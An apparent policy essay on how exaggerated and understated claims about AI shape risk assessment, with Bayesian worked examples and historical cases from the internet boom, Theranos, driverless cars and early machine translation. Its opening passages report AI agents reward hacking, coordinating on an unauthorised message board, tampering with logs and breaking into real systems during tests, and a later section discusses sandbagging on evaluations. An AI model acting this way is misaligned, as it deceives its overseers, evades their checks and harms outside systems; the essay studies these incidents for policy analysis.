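Other experts considered the models' behaviour important evidence in itself. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this was the highest level of autonomy yet seen from a language model in a cyber operation. Three investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents (copies of models working on separate tasks) used an unauthorised message board, coordinated for days to make the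 scoring program accept cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. Poor security made this possible but does not explain why the agents behaved this way.

The word "rogue" is still misleading if it suggests rebellion. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor quoted by Scientific American, denied that the agent had run amok. A security practitioner argued in Cyber Daily both that the agents were reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) and that OpenAI could have avoided the incident with a properly built test environment.

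In July, Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. After a fuller investigation, it withdrew that judgment and admitted that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness.

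The July account also made Anthropic's newest model, an internal research model, look safer than later tests showed it to be. Anthropic had stressed that the model stopped on its own once it realised that its target was real. When the company reran that case, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the single good outcome may have been luck.

The rate of such incidents is also easy to misread. Anthropic's July review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated a faulty test whose only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs. The low rate across Anthropic's testing therefore doesn't show how the model would behave whenever it had both an open connection and no permitted way to finish its task.

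Both explanations can be true, because these break-ins needed an open route and a model that would use it. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all its incidents. Changing the model also helped. Two newer models took harmful actions in only about 30% of the recreated runs, though it is unclear how well a simulation predicts their behaviour on the real internet. These findings are Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and the company has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

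The explanation that officials accept affects which remedy they choose:

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The company was negligent | Liability, security standards, better isolation | Misbehaviour by models that need internet access for their normal work |
| The model misbehaved | Different training, more behavioural tests, a pause | Badly secured test environments |
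| The story is publicity | None | Both problems |

Isolation is probably the quickest remedy for tests, but companies can't isolate the agents they sell to work on the open internet. Outsiders also need to check Anthropic's view that the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and its claim that the safeguards on its public models would add protection.

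Gebru and Bender are right that a company can benefit from blaming its product, but it can also benefit from blaming its equipment. Anthropic sells its models partly on their good behaviour, so its July explanation protected that selling point, and its correction was more damaging than the original account. Calling a model's behaviour dangerous doesn't necessarily excuse the company, which trained the model and decided how to test it. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, called for the industry to slow down or pause and for companies to be liable for the harm they cause. METR urged independent investigations of root causes, which would be useful whichever explanation proved more important.

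### From claims to policy

On 23 July, two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the Hugging Face attack as an example. It would require large developers to be able to slow or shut down their most powerful models on government orders, though this is of little use while nobody has noticed a problem. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the draft was dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the attack, so the attack was used to support the bill but didn't prompt it. The bill's duty to report incidents excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have required OpenAI to report this attack, which happened during a test.

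It is harder to show that overclaiming leads people to adopt AI too quickly. In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Green (2026) argues that hype speeds AI's spread and concentrates power in the industry. He thinks these effects make hype a problem, rather than its inaccuracy, so he recommends organised opposition instead of teaching people to judge claims better. Green may be right about power, since an accurate claim can enrich a company as much as a false one. But officials choosing safeguards still need to know whether the claim is true.

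Thais gives a documented example of overclaiming in sales, in which Amazon, to encourage adoption, misrepresented how police could use its facial recognition software. The example doesn't show that police adopted the software sooner as a result. That effect is plausible but has so far only been argued.

The same is true of the claim that fear of future AI draws attention from present harms. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) pointed to voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies. They covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which largely exempted the products then on sale. The limited scope is documented, but O'Shaughnessy didn't show that talk of superintelligence caused it, and he noted that companies such as OpenAI had lobbied for the limit. Today's leading models are far more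 powerful than those of 2023 and would fall within that scope.

Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, makes the broader accusation that the press's obsession with doomsday hides the failure of the regulators meant to protect the public. But the break-ins are already doing harm, and an agency too weak to enforce today's rules would also struggle to enforce rules for stronger models. Reporting on future dangers could therefore help the case for repairing those agencies.

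Overclaiming might also make companies and states compete more recklessly. Newport, who doubts that superintelligence is achievable, argues that pursuing it leads companies to run reckless experiments. O'Shaughnessy worried that belief that superintelligence is imminent could push the US government towards more extreme restrictions on China's access to chips. Neither gives a documented case in which an inflated belief changed a decision.

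Suppose a company plans six months of safety tests, then cuts them to two after hearing that a rival will launch a much stronger model in three months. If the rival's model arrives a year late, the company has given up four months of testing for nothing. But it might have made the same cut if the claim had been true, so even with its internal records, it would be hard to tell how much of the haste was due to exaggeration and how much to competition.

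## How does underclaiming bias a risk assessment?

An exaggerated claim gives officials something to check, but when a company understates what its model can do, they may see no claim at all. The more reliably the company reports real dangers, the more the lack of a report should reassure them.

Suppose again that 10% of new models have a certain dangerous ability, and that a company wrongly announces a danger for 5% of the models that don't. The probability that a model is dangerous when the company says nothing is

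P = p × (1 − t) / (p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × (1 − f))

Suppose the initial probability of a danger is 10%, and the company announces a danger 5% of the time when none exists. If it announces 90% of real dangers, the probability of danger when it announces none is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.855), or 1.2%. If it announces only 30% of them, that probability is 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.855), or 7.6%.

Now suppose that an inspection costs 3 and would prevent a loss of 100 if the model is dangerous. It is worth up to 1.2 after the first company's silence and up to 7.6 after the second's, so officials should pay for it only in the second case. The table shows the total cost over 1,000 models, counting only those about which the company says nothing:

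| Officials' policy | Company announces 90% of dangers | Company announces 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect no silent models | 1,000 | 7,000 |
| Inspect every silent model | 2,595 | 2,775 |

Officials who mistake the second company for the first lose 7,000 when they could have spent 2,775. Inspections save more than they cost if the company announces fewer than about 74% of real dangers, but nobody knows that share for any AI company. The share can be low even when a company acts in good faith, because it can't announce an ability that its tests missed.

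### Bowman's warning

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) gave the first full account of the problem. Samuel Bowman, who studied language technology at New York University, thought that researchers reacting against hype had begun to imply that the best systems were much weaker than they were. He also acknowledged the hype, citing as one example a prominent 2018 paper that greatly exaggerated how close machine translation had come to human quality.

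Some papers cited the failures of old models as evidence about new ones. In 2017, researchers found a simple way to alter reading-comprehension questions to fool leading AI systems but not people. The best system in that study scored 81 on the ordinary questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019, a newer system scored 69 on that harder set, but a prize-winning 2020 paper still cited the 2017 result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

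Other papers cited a philosophical argument as if it had shown that particular models performed badly. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning connects language to things outside it. Bowman accepted this under their definition of meaning, but pointed out that it doesn't predict how well a system will do on text-only tasks. A program could translate a contract perfectly and still have no access to meaning in this sense. One of the papers that cited the argument used it to justify a new training technique, even though the model would still have learned from text alone.

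The design of a test can also make a model look incapable. People build adversarial test sets by questioning a model and keeping the questions it gets wrong. Suppose a model answers 95% of 20,000 questions correctly, and a researcher makes a new test from the 1,000 it missed. The model will score 0% on the new test, and similar models will also do badly. Bowman called such scores meaningless as measures of ability. Even a careful person would score 0% on a test made only of questions where they had disagreed with the majority. The June 2026 mathematics test had a milder form of this bias, because several public models had already failed each of its ten problems.

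Bowman measured how far analysis lagged behind the technology by taking a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT, a model from autumn 2018. The median lag was nearly three years, compared with two years in a similar check of a conference later that year. Ten papers is a small sample, and Bowman accepted that good analysis takes time, but the choice of model could change the result completely. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. The two models worked so similarly that researchers could have tested both with little extra effort.

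Bowman expected underclaiming to cause two harms. First, researchers would lose credibility with the people they most needed to persuade. For example, a company that sees its hiring software working well has little reason to trust researchers who say such software doesn't understand language, and may then ignore their accurate warning that the software is biased. Second, society would prepare badly for abilities it believed were far off.

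Bowman gave no example of either harm occurring, so both were predictions. Later events fit the worry about preparation. He expected upheavals over "many years or decades", and within five years AI models were breaking into real companies' systems during tests. But nobody has shown that underclaiming is why those companies were unprepared.

As a remedy, he proposed a rule that anyone describing a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it. He deliberately didn't propose the same rule for successes, because developers try to preserve successes in the next model and fix failures.

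### The lag in 2025 and 2026

Published evaluations still lag behind the newest models. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models and recorded the age of the newest model in each. The median age rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. That is about half the lag in Bowman's sample, but companies now replace their models much faster. Among the 2026 publications whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

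Faster journals would help only a little. Gabashvili had the date of receipt for some of the articles that a newer model had overtaken by publication. In 80.6% of those cases, the newer model was already out when the journal received the manuscript.

In medicine, the most rigorous studies test the oldest models. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found that the average lag between a model's release and a study of it grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen in spring 2026. The median randomised trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review. Trial length doesn't seem to be the main cause, because 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating. Trials of current models lagged no more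 than other studies, though there were only 22 of them. A health regulator who sensibly gives randomised trials the most weight will therefore favour evidence about old models.

An old result misleads readers most when they take it for a result about AI in general. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) estimates that, among papers testing language models in fields such as medicine, law and education, 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. The best model tested in the median paper was 10.45 points behind the leading public model on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

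The size of the gap is uncertain because Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate when most tests took place. In the 746 papers that gave a date and a model with a known index score, the gap was only 3.52 points. Gringras and Salahshoor also didn't repeat any tests, so they can't say how many findings would change with a better model.

People who don't intend to mislead officials can still give them outdated findings. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) studied public comments to US agencies and found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research evidence than other commenters. An agency that relies on these groups gets better-supported arguments, but some of the research may be about models that nobody uses any more.

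### What a failed test establishes

A model that passes a fair test can do the task, but failing gives only a lower bound on its ability, because it might succeed with better elicitation. For example, a different scaffold changed Kimi K2 Thinking's programming score by up to 15 points, and a second run raised GPT-5 Pro's total on FrontierMath.

Several shortcuts in the same test can hide most of a model's ability. Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and estimate how much of it would remain if a tester took shortcuts such as using a cheaper model, turning off reasoning or removing tools. Removing the scaffold keeps 53% of the score, for example, and removing tools keeps 69%. When they multiply all their estimates, about 12% of the original score remains, which would mean a score of roughly 10%.

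That figure is only illustrative. The comparison for tools also switches from a Claude model to GPT-4o, so some of the loss comes from the change of model, and three other estimates have a similar flaw. Multiplying the estimates also assumes that the losses are independent, but a model that can reason longer may need its tools less. The arithmetic still shows how quickly small losses compound, since nine shortcuts that each preserve 95% of a score together leave 63% of it (0.95⁹).

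These effects matter most near a capability threshold, where a hurried test can score a model just below a threshold it has crossed. To avoid this, a company has to put as much effort into elicitation as an attacker would, or set the threshold lower to leave a margin. Attackers can also build better scaffolds after the release, so a model can cross the threshold without being changed. But if the margin is too wide, harmless models will trigger expensive safeguards.

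Some companies have accepted this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework in which the company promises to match elicitation to the resources of the attackers it considers, using extra training, several cooperating copies of the model, and any tools that improve the model's performance. The reviewers gave that part of the framework 75%. They wanted to know what resources the company assumed attackers had, because outsiders can't otherwise judge whether the effort was sufficient.

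Failed tests are weaker still as evidence when the harm is rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to either 1 in 1,000 dangerous prompts or 1 in 2,000, and both rates seem equally likely. Testers try 520 prompts, the number in a well-known benchmark, and get no harmful answers. The probability of this result at the higher rate, divided by its probability at the lower rate, is

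(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

The probability that the higher rate is correct falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would reduce that probability to 7%. Kaur concludes that existing safety benchmarks are good enough for common harms but about a thousand times too small for rare catastrophic ones.

Skilled attackers can provide much more evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team can get harmful answers from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If that team fails once, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. In Kaur's example, about 4,400 prompts from the list would provide the same evidence. A team that succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models would learn nothing from a failure, however high its success rate.

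These calculations all assume that failures are independent of each other. That assumption is false if a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. One decision to hold back could then produce every failure, and asking thousands more questions would add almost no evidence. Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2025 that models could often tell when they were being evaluated, so tests might underestimate the harm the models could do after release.

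*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists efficient methods for inferring rare or suppressed abilities, which ordinary tests can miss, as an open problem. It adds that techniques for drawing out more dangerous abilities may be too sensitive to share. If companies keep their best techniques secret for that reason, outside testers will tend to get lower scores than the companies do.

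### Models the public can't use

Outsiders who test only public models will underestimate what AI companies can do, as First Proof's February round showed in mathematics. Published safety tests may also not reflect how companies run their models internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a briefing in which GovAI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning said that companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards switched off, and sometimes before much safety testing. Chan didn't tie this to a particular incident, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that the models in the summer's break-ins ran without safeguards that they use on public versions. An assessment of the public versions would have understated the risk from these internal tests.

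Holding back a model for safety widens the gap between what the public knows AI can do and what it can actually do. Anthropic's pause in general releases keeps its newest models from criminals, but also from university researchers and independent testers. During the pause, an official who looks up Anthropic's public test results will see what its older models could do.

### Findings withheld for security

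Companies also withhold what their models have found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers developed with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish them safely.

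Outsiders could then check the work. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme. The AES result is harder to verify, since it only makes an attack faster. A Lean proof can help if experts check its formal statement.

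In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that help to secure the internet. Because the flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they have always existed. They don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The statement names no algorithm, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

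There are good reasons for this secrecy. If the flaw is in the mathematics, organisations have to replace the algorithm, which takes much longer than installing an update. Anthropic and OpenAI don't expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027, and a published attack would help criminals and hostile governments until everyone else had moved too. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that the companies recommended a faster switch to post-quantum methods. That was the most useful advice to make public, and an organisation can begin the switch without knowing how the attacks work.

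Outsiders can't check the companies' assurance that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public", and official descriptions didn't settle the question. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. On the same day, the agency and two other federal bodies issued a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the week's conflicting warnings rattled markets. A bank that can't replace all its systems at once would also like to know which are weakest.

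Secrecy also makes the models hard to assess. The discoveries might show that AI can now break cryptography in everyday use, or only that it has somewhat improved an attack that is still impractical. Independent cryptographers with confidential access could tell the public which is closer to the truth without revealing the method.

### How much evidence should officials wait for?

The post-quantum standards are a case in which preparing early helped. Cryptographers developed them because they predicted that quantum computers would one day break the older methods. The standards now also protect against weaknesses that AI found first. If officials had refused to prepare until someone demonstrated an attack, they would have had no replacement ready.

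*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before acting can keep that evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because an engineer's email about a defect can be used against them in court. And a new kind of disaster leaves no record until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

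Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's campaign against regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues apply the same suspicion to AI researchers, pointing out that a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy didn't disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies.

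The comparison with tobacco companies has limits. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, makes much the same argument as Casper and colleagues but notes that some leaders of AI companies publicly emphasise the risks of their products, which tobacco executives did not. She adds that they may do so partly to gain influence over the rules. Tobacco companies also hid findings about people who were already ill, while many of the feared harms from AI haven't happened. A company's bad motive for demanding evidence of those harms doesn't make the existing evidence any stronger.

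The opposing view is that weak evidence produces bad rules. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, argued that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of other computer systems. Casado is a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, so he has a financial interest in light regulation.

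Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but want stronger reasons for rules that restrict people before any harm has occurred. They point out that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather help hospitals, schools and power companies protect themselves with defenses that work no matter which model an attacker uses.

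The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they are mostly discussing different rules. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these produce evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders assess risks. Kapoor and Narayanan also support transparency and audits, and their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy.

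The invented example shows why the two kinds of rule need different amounts of evidence. When a company that announces only 30% of dangers says nothing, the risk is 7.6%. That is high enough to justify an inspection that costs 3, but far too low to justify the safeguards in the earlier example, which require a risk above 20%.

Process rules can still be wasteful. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring developers to register large models "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form that takes a day to fill in. Inspections cost more. If the company that announces 90% of dangers had to undergo an inspection for every model in which it reported none, the inspections would cost 2,595 and prevent losses of only 1,000. A cheaper first step would be to make companies disclose how hard they had tried to draw out each dangerous ability, so that officials could inspect the models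 whose developers had made little effort.

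## How did exaggerated claims spread and collapse in earlier technology booms?

Many claims about AI are too recent to judge. For older technologies, it is now fairly clear how fast internet traffic grew in the 1990s, what the blood-testing company Theranos could measure, when driverless cars began to carry passengers, and how well computers translated Russian in 1966. In each case somebody exaggerated, other people spent money or changed policy as a result, and a correction eventually came, though some of the corrections went too far.

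### Internet traffic

In the late 1990s, many investors, officials and telephone companies believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko, then a mathematician at AT&T's research laboratory, showed in *Internet growth* (2000) that US traffic was doubling about once a year.

The two rates soon produce very different amounts of traffic. A year contains 3.65 periods of 100 days, so the claim implied growth of 2^3.65, or about 12.5-fold a year. Over three years, traffic would have grown nearly 2,000-fold (12.5³) at the claimed rate, but at the true rate it grew 8-fold (2³). A company that built enough capacity for the claimed growth would have used 0.4% of it.

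Odlyzko showed with a rough calculation that the claim was wrong. He used another common version of it, a doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year. The main US network carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have raised that to roughly 240 million terabytes a month. Even with 500 million users, a generous estimate, that would be 1.5 million bits per second per user around the clock. Most people had modems that sent at most 28,000 bits per second. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and averaged 5,000 bits per second while connected, or about 200 when averaged over the whole day.

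The claim had once been true. Traffic grew about a hundredfold during 1995 and 1996, then went back to doubling each year. Outsiders couldn't easily see the change, because the US government had stopped funding the main network and the private companies that took over kept their figures secret. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, noted that the true growth figures took five years to emerge.

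Meanwhile, increasingly authoritative sources repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that an industry association traced it to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, the owner of UUNET, which was one of the largest carriers of internet traffic. In April 1998 the claim appeared in the US Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*. Page 8 attributes the estimate to UUNET, but page 2 states it as fact, just after a warning that reliable statistics were hard to find. The news agency AP then reported the figure with the attribution "the government said", without mentioning that it came from a company that sold network capacity.

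People who later looked for the original evidence found very little. In a post to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) traced the reference on page 8 to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. TaoSecurity's blog post *Words Matter* (2003) found a different source in the notes: a phone interview with someone at J.D. Power and Associates, a firm best known for customer surveys.

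O'Dell himself doesn't seem to have kept claiming that traffic grew so fast. In May 2000 he told a conference that UUNET's capacity, the amount of traffic its network could carry, doubled every four months. Late that year he wrote that traffic doubled annually while capacity grew eightfold. Listeners who confused the two were treating UUNET's expansion of its network as proof that customers needed the extra capacity.

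Executives and former officials repeated the claim. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the network company Level 3, cited it to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre in the United States could not possibly meet demand. Gerald Faulhaber, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Knowledge at Wharton that companies had laid fibre "believing that was the right forecast". Odlyzko later estimated that the companies had spent $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere.

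The claim wasn't the only cause. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue that the episode makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation. Some people also exaggerated the waste. According to Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?*, a guess that carriers were using only 5% of their fibre sounded plausible because people confused it with a different measure. The bank Merrill Lynch had put the share at 35%.

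Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman published their lower estimate in October 1998, six months after the Commerce Department's report, but the claim survived until the boom ended. Many experienced engineers knew by then that it was false. Odlyzko's *Summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) collects their reasons for keeping quiet. Some didn't want to criticise a member of a small profession in front of outsiders. Genuity, a smaller carrier, feared that speaking up would make people suspect it was losing customers. Others found the claim useful when they asked their bosses for money.

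AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Its managers hadn't heard of the research that Odlyzko had publicised within the company. He met them at the end of 2000 and convinced them that growth was slower. Many of them seemed disappointed, even though this meant that their division, whose traffic was growing fourfold a year, was gaining on the market instead of falling behind.

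The crash then made it easy to underestimate the internet. Odlyzko's later paper *Internet Traffic Growth* reports that traffic kept nearly doubling each year, so the bankruptcies did not mean that people had lost interest in the internet.

### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and later claimed that it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The idea had some basis, since people with diabetes had long measured their blood sugar this way. But Theranos had no machine that could run a wide range of tests on so little blood. The pharmacy chain Walgreens began offering Theranos tests in September 2013, and investors soon valued Theranos at $9 billion.

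In March 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of Theranos, of raising more than $700 million through fraud. It said that the company's own machine could perform only a few kinds of test, and that Theranos ran most patients' tests on other manufacturers' machines. Holmes had told investors to expect revenue of more than $100 million in 2014, but actual revenue was a little over $100,000.

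Theranos called its methods trade secrets and published almost nothing that other scientists could check. As a private company it didn't have to publish its accounts, and US drug regulators rarely reviewed tests that a laboratory designed and ran itself. Its board included former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger and former defence secretary William Perry, but few of the directors knew much about blood testing. Much of the money came from rich families with no special knowledge of it either, and each new investor could take the famous names on the board as a sign that somebody must have checked the technology.

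Patients could not check their results, because a wrong potassium reading looks just like a right one. Laboratories must regularly pass an outside test, in which they use the same methods as for patients to analyse samples whose contents the organisers know. Tyler Shultz, a young employee and George Shultz's grandson, complained that Theranos ran these samples on machines bought from other companies instead of its own. Meta did something similar, though far less serious, when it promoted Llama 4 with a score from a different version of the model.

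George Shultz at first believed Holmes over his grandson Tyler. Tyler and other former employees then talked to John Carreyrou of The Wall Street Journal, who published his first article in October 2015, 25 months after the Walgreens launch. Erika Cheung, who had worked in the laboratory, wrote to the federal agency that oversees laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and Theranos later voided two years of results from its own machines. The company closed in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her of defrauding patients.

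Outsiders could have raised the alarm about Theranos earlier by buying its tests and comparing the results with those of other laboratories. In July 2015, researchers from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai had 60 healthy adults tested by Theranos and by two large, established laboratories. Theranos reported abnormal results 1.6 times as often as the other two. The researchers didn't need access to the company's secrets, but their study didn't appear until March 2016, when the scandal was already public.

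### Driverless cars

Forecasts about driverless cars were specific enough that the public could see them fail. In 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to use the cars within five years. General Motors planned to launch a large driverless service in 2019. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Teslas would be able to work as driverless taxis the following year. All three dates passed without the promised cars. But missed dates correct exaggerated claims slowly, because investors have to commit their money before the date arrives, and a company can announce a new date when it misses the old one.

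Journalists often ranked self-driving car companies by their disengagements, the times when the software failed or the driver had to take over for safety. California requires companies that test with a human driver on board to report these each year. For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, reported one every 13,219 miles. Baidu's lower rate did not establish that its technology had overtaken Waymo's.

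Six events are too few to support that conclusion. If disengagements happen at random, Baidu's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about one per 8,000 miles to one per 49,000. The companies also chose their own roads and decided which interventions counted. A company could improve its rate by driving on easier streets, or by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

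The most serious failure of reporting followed a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's early public account emphasised the other driver and left out the dragging.

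California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had also shown it a video that ended before the dragging, and that the department learned the rest from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm hired by Cruise found that Cruise staff had tried to play the full video to officials but had trouble with their internet connection, and that they hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

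The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise.

Critics who concluded that driverless taxis would never work were also wrong. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, about eight years after Brin predicted it would take five. In 2025, Waymo provided more than 14 million rides with nobody at the wheel, and Baidu runs a large service in China. These cars work only in chosen areas, so they don't fulfil the boldest forecasts.

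Experts on hype also struggled with timing. In 2019 Brent Goldfarb, a business professor at the University of Maryland, said a bubble was forming in driverless cars. He also told Maryland Today, in *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, that he thought Tesla was overvalued. Tesla's share price rose more than tenfold over the next two years. That doesn't prove the shares were worth the money, but an investor who had bet against them would have lost heavily.

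### Two reports on early AI

In January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its designers had chosen sentences that fit those limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, suggested that machines might translate in important fields within five years, perhaps three. Newspapers repeated the forecast, and US agencies that wanted to read Soviet science spent about $20 million on research over the next decade.

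In 1964 these agencies asked for an independent review, and the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), with seven members under John Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee compared the cost, speed and quality of human and machine translation, had readers rate how clear and faithful the translations were, and studied whether the government was short of translators. In its November 1966 report, it concluded that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It found no shortage of translators and "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

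The committee described the translation systems of 1966 fairly. Its assessment of demand was less reliable, because it looked mainly at what US agencies needed and gave little thought to people who might accept a rough translation if it was cheap. It also recommended more research on language and computers, along with tools to help human translators, but the agencies paid more attention to its criticism, and US funding for machine translation almost disappeared for about a decade.

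British AI went through something similar. The Science Research Council, which paid for much university research, asked James Lighthill, a mathematician and expert on fluid flow who had never worked on AI, to review the field. His 1973 report divided it into automation for industry and science, computer models of the brain, and attempts to connect the two by building general-purpose robots. He saw value in automation and brain models but thought the robot research had failed to deliver what its supporters had promised.

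Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities grows too fast for a program to search them all. If a game offers 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 900 ways to play two turns but 729 million ways to play six. Programs that handled a few toy blocks on a table could therefore fail completely in an ordinary room.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, replied that Lighthill's three categories left out the field's main purpose, to study how to solve problems, whether or not the solution resembled a brain. The council nevertheless ended its support for AI at all but a few universities. In 1983, worried about competition from Japan, the British government announced a £350 million computing programme that included AI.

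Both reports corrected real exaggeration. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, had written in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In the late 1950s, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost 40.

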